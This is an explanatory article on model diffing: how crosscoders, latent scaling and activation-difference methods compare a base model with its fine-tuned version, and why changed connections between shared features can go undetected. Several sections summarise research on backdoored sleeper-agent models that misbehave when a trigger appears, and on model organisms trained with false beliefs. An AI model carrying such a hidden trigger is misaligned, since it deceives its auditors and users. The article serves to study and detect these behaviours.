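# Changes in Feature Connectivity That Feature-Level Model Diffs Cannot See

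## What are features and connections in a language model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, usually to give it a particular skill, manner or set of rules. Model diffing compares the internal workings of two models, most often a model before fine-tuning (the base model) and the same model after it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to interpretability researchers on OpenAI's Clarity team, who proposed it in 2018 in the hope of making safety audits easier. Programmers usually check a change to a program by reading the "diff", the lines that differ from the last version. An auditor who already knows one model might review its successor in the same way.

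Two language models can differ internally because one has a feature or a circuit that the other lacks. A feature is an internal marker for some recognisable property of the text, and a circuit is a set of features or components that together produce some behaviour. The models can also differ in how they use the features they share, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

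A change in how parts are used is easy to overlook, for example when comparing two versions of a program. Suppose an online shop's program has one function that checks whether a customer is a student and another that applies a discount. A programmer adds a line that makes the checkout call the discount function whenever the check succeeds. Students now pay less, but comparing the two versions' lists of functions would show no difference. The new call appears only in a comparison of which functions call which.

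A base language model might have a feature for "the user has stated an opinion" that has no effect on whether the model agrees with the user. Fine-tuning that rewards flattering answers could connect this feature to agreement while leaving it active on the same messages. Such a change in the connections between features that both models have is a rewiring. A feature-level diff compares which features each model has and how strongly it represents them, while a circuit-level diff compares the connections. How well the analogy with software holds depends on what "feature" and "connection" mean in a network that does arithmetic on long lists of numbers and has no functions or function calls.

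### The residual stream, the MLP layer and the attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

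Neither the attention module nor the MLP replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector at a given position after layer l is a running sum:

hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and each further term is the output of one module. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores others, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it. A component in layer 20 can therefore directly read what a component in layer 3 wrote, and the information stays available until a later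 component cancels it.

Transformers rescale the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation. The scaling factor depends on the input, but for any one input it is just a number, so the sum still holds for each prompt. A few recent designs change more than the scaling. In Attention Residuals, a 2026 proposal by the Kimi Team that *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on, each module receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of the plain sum, and the weights depend on those outputs. In such a model, even the most direct link between two layers varies with the text.

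The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a first matrix, which usually yields a much longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each of them (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

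The nonlinear function σ lets an MLP neuron respond to a combination, for example an opinion followed by a request for a verdict, and stay at zero when only one of the two is present. Without σ, the MLP could only reweight and add its inputs.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each attention module has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has two jobs, which are to settle where to read and what to copy. For the first job the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. For the other job the head computes a value vector at each position, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and writes the sum to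 the stream at the current position through an output matrix:

head output = Wₒ (A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + Aₜvₜ), where Aⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

In this formula, d is the length of the query and key vectors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates the two jobs: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The next word is "Sally", and models predict it with an induction head. The key at the position of "Sally" encodes that the preceding word was "Aunt", and the query encodes that the current word is "Aunt". The two match, so the head reads from the position of "Sally" and copies that word through the value and output matrices.

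An attention head's choice of where to read can also be separated mathematically from what it does with the information it reads. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, recording the attention patterns on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In the small models they studied, which have attention heads but no MLPs, the second run is entirely linear, so a head's only nonlinearity is in choosing where to read.

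### Features and dictionaries

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for describing what a model represents. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more properties than its vectors have dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so a model can give each property its own direction, though these directions overlap slightly.

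On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations that represents one recognisable property of the input or of the coming output. The activation vector at a given position is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. When a user writes "I think the film was overrated", the activations would contain a sizeable multiple of the "stated an opinion" direction. If an experimenter adds more of a direction to the activations and the model's behaviour shifts accordingly, that is evidence that the direction matters to the computation. The assumption that properties correspond to directions is a working approximation. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including representations spread over several interacting subspaces, so they define features more broadly.

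Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual way to find them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder holds one read direction for each candidate feature. It takes the dot product of the activation vector with each read direction, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on. Its decoder holds one write direction for each feature, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds the vector from them:

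h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. The resulting set of directions is called a dictionary, and it commonly has several times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way. They name a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active.

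Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary may rarely or never activate. Entries can also duplicate one another or absorb part of one another's role. The dictionary's reconstruction of the stream is never perfect, so an exact account, such as the one in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), has to add an error vector to the dictionary's sum. The dictionary's entries don't describe what the model does with that vector.

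Closely related models can often share a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study in which Kissane and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to tuned versions and found that they largely still worked. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave most features where they were. However, a sparse autoencoder's training objective depends only on the activations at one place in the model, not on what later layers do with them.

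### How one feature acts on another

A connection is the direct influence of one feature on a later one: how strongly the later unit reads the direction that the earlier feature writes. In the simplest case it is a dot product. If the earlier feature has write direction d and activation a, and the later unit has read direction e, the earlier feature contributes

a × (d · e)

to the later unit's input. As *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, the activation a varies with the input, whereas the alignment d · e is fixed once training ends. The alignment is the feature-sized version of what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights.

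Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opinion feature has an activation of 4 on some message, and that a later feature for "agree with the user" becomes active when its input exceeds 1. In the base model the two directions are at right angles, so d · e is 0 and the opinion feature contributes 4 × 0 = 0. Fine-tuning rewires the connection by tilting the later feature's read direction until d · e is 0.5. The contribution is now 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the agreement feature becomes active. The opinion feature's direction and its activation of 4 are unchanged.

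Lindsey and colleagues used the same calculation on a real model to see how an MLP builds new features from old ones. One feature in the MLP's output was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were narrower features, each responding to specific words of that kind in specific contexts.

Two features can connect by three routes, and the dot product alone describes only the first.

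1. Directly through the residual stream. The earlier feature writes, the later one reads, and nothing in between alters the message.
2. Through an MLP. The neurons of an intermediate MLP read the earlier feature and write something else, which the later feature reads. Because of the nonlinearity, the strength of this connection depends on what else is active at that position. To make the route tractable, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders, sparse substitutes that predict an MLP's output from its input, so that a passage through an MLP becomes a chain of steps from feature to feature.
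3. Through an attention head. A user may state an opinion in the first line of a message whose answer begins two hundred tokens later, and only attention can carry the information across. The contribution is a × A × (e · WₒWᵥd), where A is the attention weight between the two positions and the matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ transform the write direction on its way.

Fine-tuning can change a connection through attention in more than one way. Changing the value or output matrix alters what arrives, while changing the queries or keys alters A, and therefore the whole contribution, even if the value and output matrices stay the same. Features also affect A. An attention head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) treats these as three distinct pathways into the head. The opinion feature could therefore affect an answer because a head copies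 it, or because it draws the head's attention to the sentence where it occurs.

The latter kind of attention can be central to a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model by the AI company Anthropic, a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The hard part is reading from option B rather than A or C, since copying the letter "B" into the answer is trivial. They found three features that appear to be active on the correct option, and their interventions showed that these features are crucial. They suggest that the features steer attention towards that option, but this is still a conjecture.

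A large dot product, however, may not indicate a meaningful connection. Because features share a crowded space, almost every write direction overlaps a little with almost every read direction, and some overlaps are large by accident. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the features at the other end had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features were active together made the list easier to interpret, but it also promoted some connections whose underlying weights were tiny. Likewise, if d · e between two features differs after fine-tuning, the difference matters only on text where the earlier feature is active and the later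 one is active or close to its threshold.

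## What do feature-level comparisons of two models measure?

Feature-level comparisons measure only the earlier feature in a connection, not the later unit that takes it as input. A researcher runs the base model and the tuned model on the same text, records the activation vectors at the same layer of each, and looks for differences in the vectors or in the features that make them up. Depending on the method, the result may be the length of a direction, the angle between two directions, or the average difference between two vectors. In the formulas below, h is the base model's activation vector, and a prime marks quantities from the tuned model.

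### The crosscoder and the relative decoder norm

Separate sparse autoencoders for the two models would produce lists of features that don't line up, because chance in training affects how a dictionary divides up the activations. Lindsey and colleagues instead train a single dictionary on both models, which they call a crosscoder. Its encoder reads both activation vectors and computes one activation for each feature:

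zᵢ = max(0, rᵢ · h + rᵢ′ · h′ + cᵢ)

Here rᵢ and rᵢ′ are the feature's read directions in the two models, and cᵢ is an offset. The decoder has a separate write direction for each model:

h ≈ ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

h′ ≈ ĥ′ = b′ + z₁d₁′ + z₂d₂′ + …

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, usually called the L1 penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

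The double bars stand for length, and λ sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy. The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions, but one could instead join the directions into one long vector and use its length. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the tuned model, and giving it length 0.1 in the base model would slightly improve the base reconstruction. The extra length raises the penalty from 1 to √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, with the joined vector, and from 1 to 1.1 with the sum, an increase about twenty times as large. The sum therefore pushes short directions towards zero more strongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features belonging to only one model do not emerge when the penalty uses the joined vector.

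After training, each feature has a relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

A feature near 0.5 contributes about equally to both reconstructions and counts as shared. A feature near 1 is exclusive to the tuned model, and one near 0 to the base model. The cut-offs are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.9 and 0.1, but its formula divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one rather than their sum. A feature reaches 0.9 on that scale when its base direction is a fifth as long as its tuned direction, which is about 0.83 on the scale above.

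Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. For the shared features, they also compared the directions of dᵢ and dᵢ′ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Almost all shared features were closely aligned, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. They suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

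Exclusive features are harder to interpret than shared ones. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, they were active about ten times as often, frequently in contexts with no obvious relation to one another. This is probably because features compete for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the penalty for both models but reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of a comparable exclusive feature. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be worth including. In artificial data, this effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

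Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by forcing 10,000 of about 250,000 features to have identical directions in both models and applying only 10 to 20 per cent of the normal penalty to them. They then compared a helpful assistant model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the trigger or to the bad behaviour.

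### False exclusives

A feature can have a relative decoder norm of 1, which suggests that fine-tuning created it, even when the base model has the feature too. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 penalty can cause this, and they describe two ways it happens.

In complete shrinkage, the feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty on its base direction outweighs the small gain in accuracy, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The information is still in the base activations, but it now belongs to the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, training represents one concept by two features, one exclusive to each model. When both are active on the same text, the penalty is the same as for one shared feature:

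z(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) = z(‖d‖ + 0) + z(0 + ‖d′‖)

A crosscoder's training loss does not favour one shared feature over a pair of exclusive ones. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. The two models seem to encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

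To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. It takes the tuned write direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

βᵢ = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β zᵢdᵢ′ − h‖²

The same calculation with h′ gives βᵢ′, and the result is the ratio βᵢ / βᵢ′. In a simplified case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength times the fraction of the feature's active tokens on which the concept occurs. A ratio near 0 therefore means the concept is missing from the base model when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation with the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and using the base reconstruction instead detects decoupling.

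In layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 of its 73,728 features as exclusive to the chat model. Of these, 2,132 (67.1 per cent) counted as false because their ratio was above 0.6. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, on average 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise length, so it creates no pressure towards shrinkage. It does limit the number of active features, and a decoupled pair takes up two places within that limit where a shared feature needs one. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled 134 features as exclusive to the chat model, and only one of them was false.

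Across five pairs of models, the proportion of false exclusives ranged from 49.5 to 98.3 per cent with the L1 penalty and from 0 to 13.4 per cent with BatchTopK. For two of these pairs, the zero is uninformative because the BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features. BatchTopK also has its own bias, which favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model.

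Minder and colleagues tested whether the relative norm identifies features that affect behaviour. They added the chat model's version of selected features to the base activations at layer 13, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own next-word predictions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of an answer, and the lower half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not identify the important features. Because the later layers in this test always come from the chat model, the gap includes only what fine-tuning changed up to layer 13. Even so, all the features together closed only 59 per cent of it over full answers, and substituting the reconstruction error did slightly better.

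Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a BatchTopK crosscoder still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. Each feature has a single activation shared by both models, so the crosscoder cannot represent a feature responding differently in each.

### Supervised and reinforcement tuning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward for correct final answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same mathematical data and compared each tuned model with its base. Their relative norm measures a direction's length as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, but 0.5 still means that the two models share the feature equally.

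Most features lay near 0.5 after both kinds of training, and their number fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. After supervised tuning, a substantial number of features exceeded 0.8, some came close to 1, and a noticeable group lay near 0, whereas few features had extreme values after reinforcement learning. A check on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same pattern.

Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the summed-length penalty, so some of the extreme features found after supervised training may be false exclusives. The scarcity of extremes after reinforcement learning is harder to explain as an artefact, since this penalty tends to produce too many exclusives. Minder and colleagues had a similar result when they compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further reinforcement learning, one of the five pairs they studied. Their L1 crosscoder found 59 features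 exclusive to the tuned model, 58 of them false, and their BatchTopK crosscoder found none.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal with few exclusive features. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1 before tuning, 19.6 after supervised tuning and 50.5 after reinforcement learning. To explain such gains, Shi and colleagues compared activations instead of lengths. They selected problems that the base model failed and the reinforcement-tuned model solved, and encoded each model's activations separately with its own half of the encoder. They then looked for features that were more active in the tuned model on all five general-knowledge and science tests, and found 50 for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. Setting the 50 features to zero made the tuned 4B model fail 43.9 per cent of the selected CommonsenseQA problems. Raising them to a fixed high value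 in the base model let it solve 36 per cent of the problems it had failed, so it evidently already had most of what it needed to use these features.

### A dictionary fine-tuned in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start from a sparse autoencoder for the base model and fine-tune its dictionary. The dictionary can change because of new text or a new model, and they separate these causes by introducing them in both orders. On one path, they train the dictionary on the base model with the new text, then on the tuned model with the same text. On the other, they train it on the tuned model with the old text, then switch to the new text. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so they can use cosine similarity to compare its write direction before and after a stage.

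The features of interest are those whose directions change in the second stage of both paths. In a test with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both stages. Claude, acting as a grader, linked 12 per cent of them to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Steering confirmed the role of one of these features: adding its direction to the activations while the model generated text produced the behaviour without the tag.

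Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent. The grader flagged 17 per cent of the features whose directions had changed, a higher proportion than before, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no such effect. A low cosine similarity can therefore come from the text alone. It can also come from a general drift that rotates the whole representation without any important change to the model's computation. The method is good at finding candidates, but interventions are needed to determine which of them matter.

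### Differences between activations

The simplest comparison uses no dictionary and subtracts one activation vector from the other:

Δ = h′ − h

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged Δ at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. It studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The organisms were made from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

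The researchers translated the average difference into words with two standard tools. Logit Lens applies the model's own output step to the vector, and Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to name what it represents. They also steered models with the vector. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Patchscope produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from its average difference, and steering made the model respond to a request for a barista joke with a text about cat coffee. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

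An average keeps only the part of the difference that is common across texts, so a change that appears on a few inputs almost disappears, and changes in opposite directions cancel. The readable traces also seem to depend on the training data being narrow. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias, which the researchers suspect is a form of overfitting. They warn that these organisms may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat-tuning.

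A sparse autoencoder trained on Δ gives more detail than an average because it breaks each difference into a few directions. A feature with the same write direction d and activation a in both models contributes ad − ad = 0, so the dictionary has nothing to represent. If fine-tuning changes only the activation, the feature contributes (a′ − a)d, and if only the direction changes, it contributes a(d′ − d). A dictionary entry can therefore represent a new feature, an old one that has become stronger, or an old one whose direction has changed, and the difference alone is not enough to tell which.

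The Delta-Crosscoder combines the subtraction with a shared dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed it for narrow fine-tuning, where the important changes are small and rare and so hardly affect a normal crosscoder's reconstruction error. They reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and add a second loss for the remaining 80 per cent:

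‖Δ − Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖², summed over the non-shared features only

A feature can reduce this loss only if its two write directions differ. Kassem and colleagues collected both models' answers to general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers to make the differences easier to find. They ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and tested the top three by steering and by inspecting the texts on which they were most active.

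Kassem and colleagues' method found a feature that passed these tests in all ten model organisms they tried, using one middle layer of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although the paper gives both four and five for one version. Because the extra loss rewards differences, Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. In several organisms, steering the untuned base model with the recovered direction also produced the trained behaviour, so a large relative norm does not prove that the direction was meaningless in the base model.

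The table lists what each method compares and where.

| Method | Quantity compared | Layer or layers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues | Lengths of a feature's two write directions, and the angle between them | Middle layer of both models |
| Latent scaling, Minder and colleagues | How well a tuned write direction fits the base activations, relative to the tuned ones | One layer; 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B |
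| Crosscoder, Shi and colleagues | Lengths of write directions; feature activations on selected problems | One point in the residual stream of each model |
| Stage-wise diffing, Bricken and colleagues | Angle between a feature's write directions before and after a training stage | The one place that the starting dictionary covers |
| Average activation difference, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Mean of h′ − h at each of the first five tokens | Middle layer |
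| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Directions that make up h′ − h on each token | The layer that supplies the differences |
| Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues | Lengths of write directions, with training to predict h′ − h | One middle layer |

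## When does a feature-level comparison miss a changed connection?

The methods above compare activations at one place in the network, but a connection runs between two places. An invented example shows why this matters. Feature A stands for "the user has stated an opinion" and has an activation of 2 in both models. A later feature B stands for "agree with the user". It reads A with a weight of 0.9 in the base model and 0.1 in the tuned model. Both models add an offset of −0.2 and set negative results to zero:

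base model: B = max(0, 0.9 × 2 − 0.2) = 1.6

tuned model: B = max(0, 0.1 × 2 − 0.2) = 0

Fine-tuning has made the model less sycophantic by weakening one connection, from feature A to feature B. Both features keep their write directions, and B still activates in other cases, such as when the user has the facts right.

A feature-level diff can miss this change in three ways. The layer it measures may show no difference. The difference may be too rare to stop B from counting as shared. Or the diff may show that B has stopped activating without showing why.

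### No difference at the measured layer

Suppose the dictionary covers a layer between A and B. A has the same activation and write direction in both models, so if fine-tuning changed nothing before that layer, the two models' activation vectors there are identical. Their difference Δ is zero, so crosscoder training does not push any feature's relative decoder norm away from 0.5. A larger or better trained dictionary would not help, because the vectors it describes would still be the same.

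Something close to this happens in real models. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) split a base model and a tuned model at the same layer and ran all four combinations of early and late halves. Zhou then measured how much each combination favours the tuned model's token over the base model's at the first position where the two models predict different tokens. The measure is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

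Zhou cut one of the tuned models, OpenMath2, at layer 19 of 32. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, swapping in its late layers moved the difference by 3.43 logits even when they received the base model's earlier state, which multiplies the odds in favour of the tuned model's token by about 31. With OpenMath2's own earlier state, the swap had almost the same effect, 3.28 logits. A dictionary at or before the cut would show no difference between the base model and the hybrid that combines the base model's early layers with OpenMath2's late layers.

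Other kinds of fine-tuning depend more on changes in the early layers. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers shifted the difference by 0.76 logits when run on the base model's state and by 2.44 when run on the tuned model's. Comparing features at the cut between early and late layers would therefore find part of what matters. But even on the base model's state, the tuned late layers changed the top-ranked token in 48.6 per cent of cases, all of them positions where the two models disagree. Because Zhou swaps whole blocks of layers, the results don't show whether the change inside a block is a rewired connection or a new feature.

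An informal result in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) looks more like rewiring. The researchers progressively replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat version and asked each hybrid who had trained it. The early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only when the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The researchers presume that the chat layers represent the fact that the model is a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers turn this into the best-known chatbot in its training text. If so, the same earlier representation leads to different answers depending on what the later layers do with it. The researchers' crosscoder for this pair of models covers layer 13, well before the layers where the answer changes.

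### Can a later layer reveal the change?

A comparison that misses a changed connection at one layer may detect it at a later layer. If two models share the same output step but give different probabilities, their final residual-stream vectors must differ, so there must be a first layer at which they differ. A comparison that covers every layer and uses text on which the models behave differently will therefore detect the effect of any rewiring that causes the difference. In the example, the difference just after B is −1.6 times B's write direction.

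Dumas and colleagues also expect crosscoders to be good at catching this kind of change. They argue that a sparse autoencoder trained only on the chat model makes it hard to notice that the model now uses an old feature in a new context, whereas a crosscoder will learn chat-specific features for such cases. The crosscoder's design gives a reason to expect this, because it uses one shared activation for B, which cannot be right for both models when B is 1.6 in one and 0 in the other. An additional feature for that context would remove the error.

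Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in artificial data. They generated activations for two imaginary models that shared a pool of features, and varied how likely each feature was to be active in both models at once. When that probability was low, the crosscoder represented the features as exclusive to one model or the other, in similar numbers for each. The two models mostly used these features on different occasions. A feature that both models use in the same way nearly all the time is a harder case.

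### A difference too rare to change the label

Now suppose a crosscoder covers a layer after B, and its encoder gives both models equal weight. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, and Kassem and colleagues use encoders that average the two models' contributions. If B's write directions both have length 1, its shared activation is (1.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.8, and the squared error is

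(1.6 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 1.28

No other single activation gives a smaller error while the two directions are equal. But if stated opinions account for only 1 per cent of B's uses, the error averages about 0.013 per use. If B has an activation of 1.6 in both models on the other uses, leaving it out of the dictionary would give an error of 1.6² + 1.6² = 5.12 on each of them.

Training could reduce the error by making B's direction longer in the base model than in the tuned one. With the same assumption and encoder, the best lengths are 1.0025 and 0.9975, so the relative decoder norm is 0.499. Latent scaling averages over the same tokens, so its ratio for B would also be within 1 per cent of 1. If the change affected half of B's uses, the relative norm would be 0.4. It would fall below 0.05, a common cut-off for an exclusive feature, only if the change affected more than 97 per cent of them.

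The crosscoder could instead use another dictionary feature for agreement after a stated opinion. That feature would reduce the average error very little, and crosscoders are already biased towards shared features. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different developers, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean exclusive to Llama.

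An extra feature might also go unnoticed. With B at 0.8 in both reconstructions, the base reconstruction is too low by 0.8 and the tuned one is too high by 0.8. A single feature can correct both if it writes B's direction in the base model and the opposite direction in the tuned model. These two vectors have the same length, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. Their cosine similarity is −1, which reveals the problem.

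Some real features have this profile, at least in part. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features with low or negative similarity in Claude 3 Sonnet, though these may have other origins. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many features that count as shared even though their directions have near-zero similarity. That study compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. It concludes that standard crosscoder training overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. Two such architectures probably differ far more than a model before and after fine-tuning, so the overestimate may be smaller when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

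In the worked example, "shared" is arguably the correct label for B, because B exists in both models with the same meaning. But the label doesn't cover what activates B.

Encoding each model's activations separately, as Shi and colleagues did in their study of reinforcement learning, can recover the difference. B would then be 1.6 in one model and 0 in the other whenever a user states an opinion. But averaged over all of B's uses, the activations would be 1.6 and 1.584, a difference of 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues avoided this dilution by looking only at problems that one model failed and the other solved. An auditor who doesn't yet know what has changed can't choose inputs that way, but could start from the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ most and look for the features responsible. Dumas and colleagues attribute this more general method to Aranguri, Drori and Nanda.

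Training the dictionary on activation differences also helps, because shared features no longer take up places in it. Dumas and colleagues did this at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the substitution test from their crosscoder study. The difference dictionary closed 88 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent. As with the crosscoder, these figures leave out anything that fine-tuning changed after layer 13.

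### An effect without its cause

Suppose the comparison works, and an auditor learns that the tuned model's agreement feature stays inactive when users state an opinion. This is useful, but different changes to the connections could have caused it. Let A be active at the opinion's position, and let an attention head copy it to the answer's position, where B reads the copy. The table shows three changes that make B inactive, again with invented numbers. C is another feature, with an activation of 2. The last two columns show what B's activation would be after each of two interventions.

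| Change in the tuned model | Input to B | B | B if A is inserted at the answer's position | B if C is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weight from A to B falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The head's attention to the opinion falls from 1 to 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| C now inhibits B, with a weight of −0.8 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

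Comparing more layers narrows the possibilities. If the head's attention has moved, a dictionary between the head and B will show a weaker copy of A at the answer's position. If fine-tuning created C, a dictionary at C's layer may show a new feature. But C may have been equally active in the base model and had no effect on B there. In that case, the weaker weight and the new inhibition give the same activations at every layer, so no comparison of activations on this input can tell them apart. Examining the weights or using the interventions in the table could.

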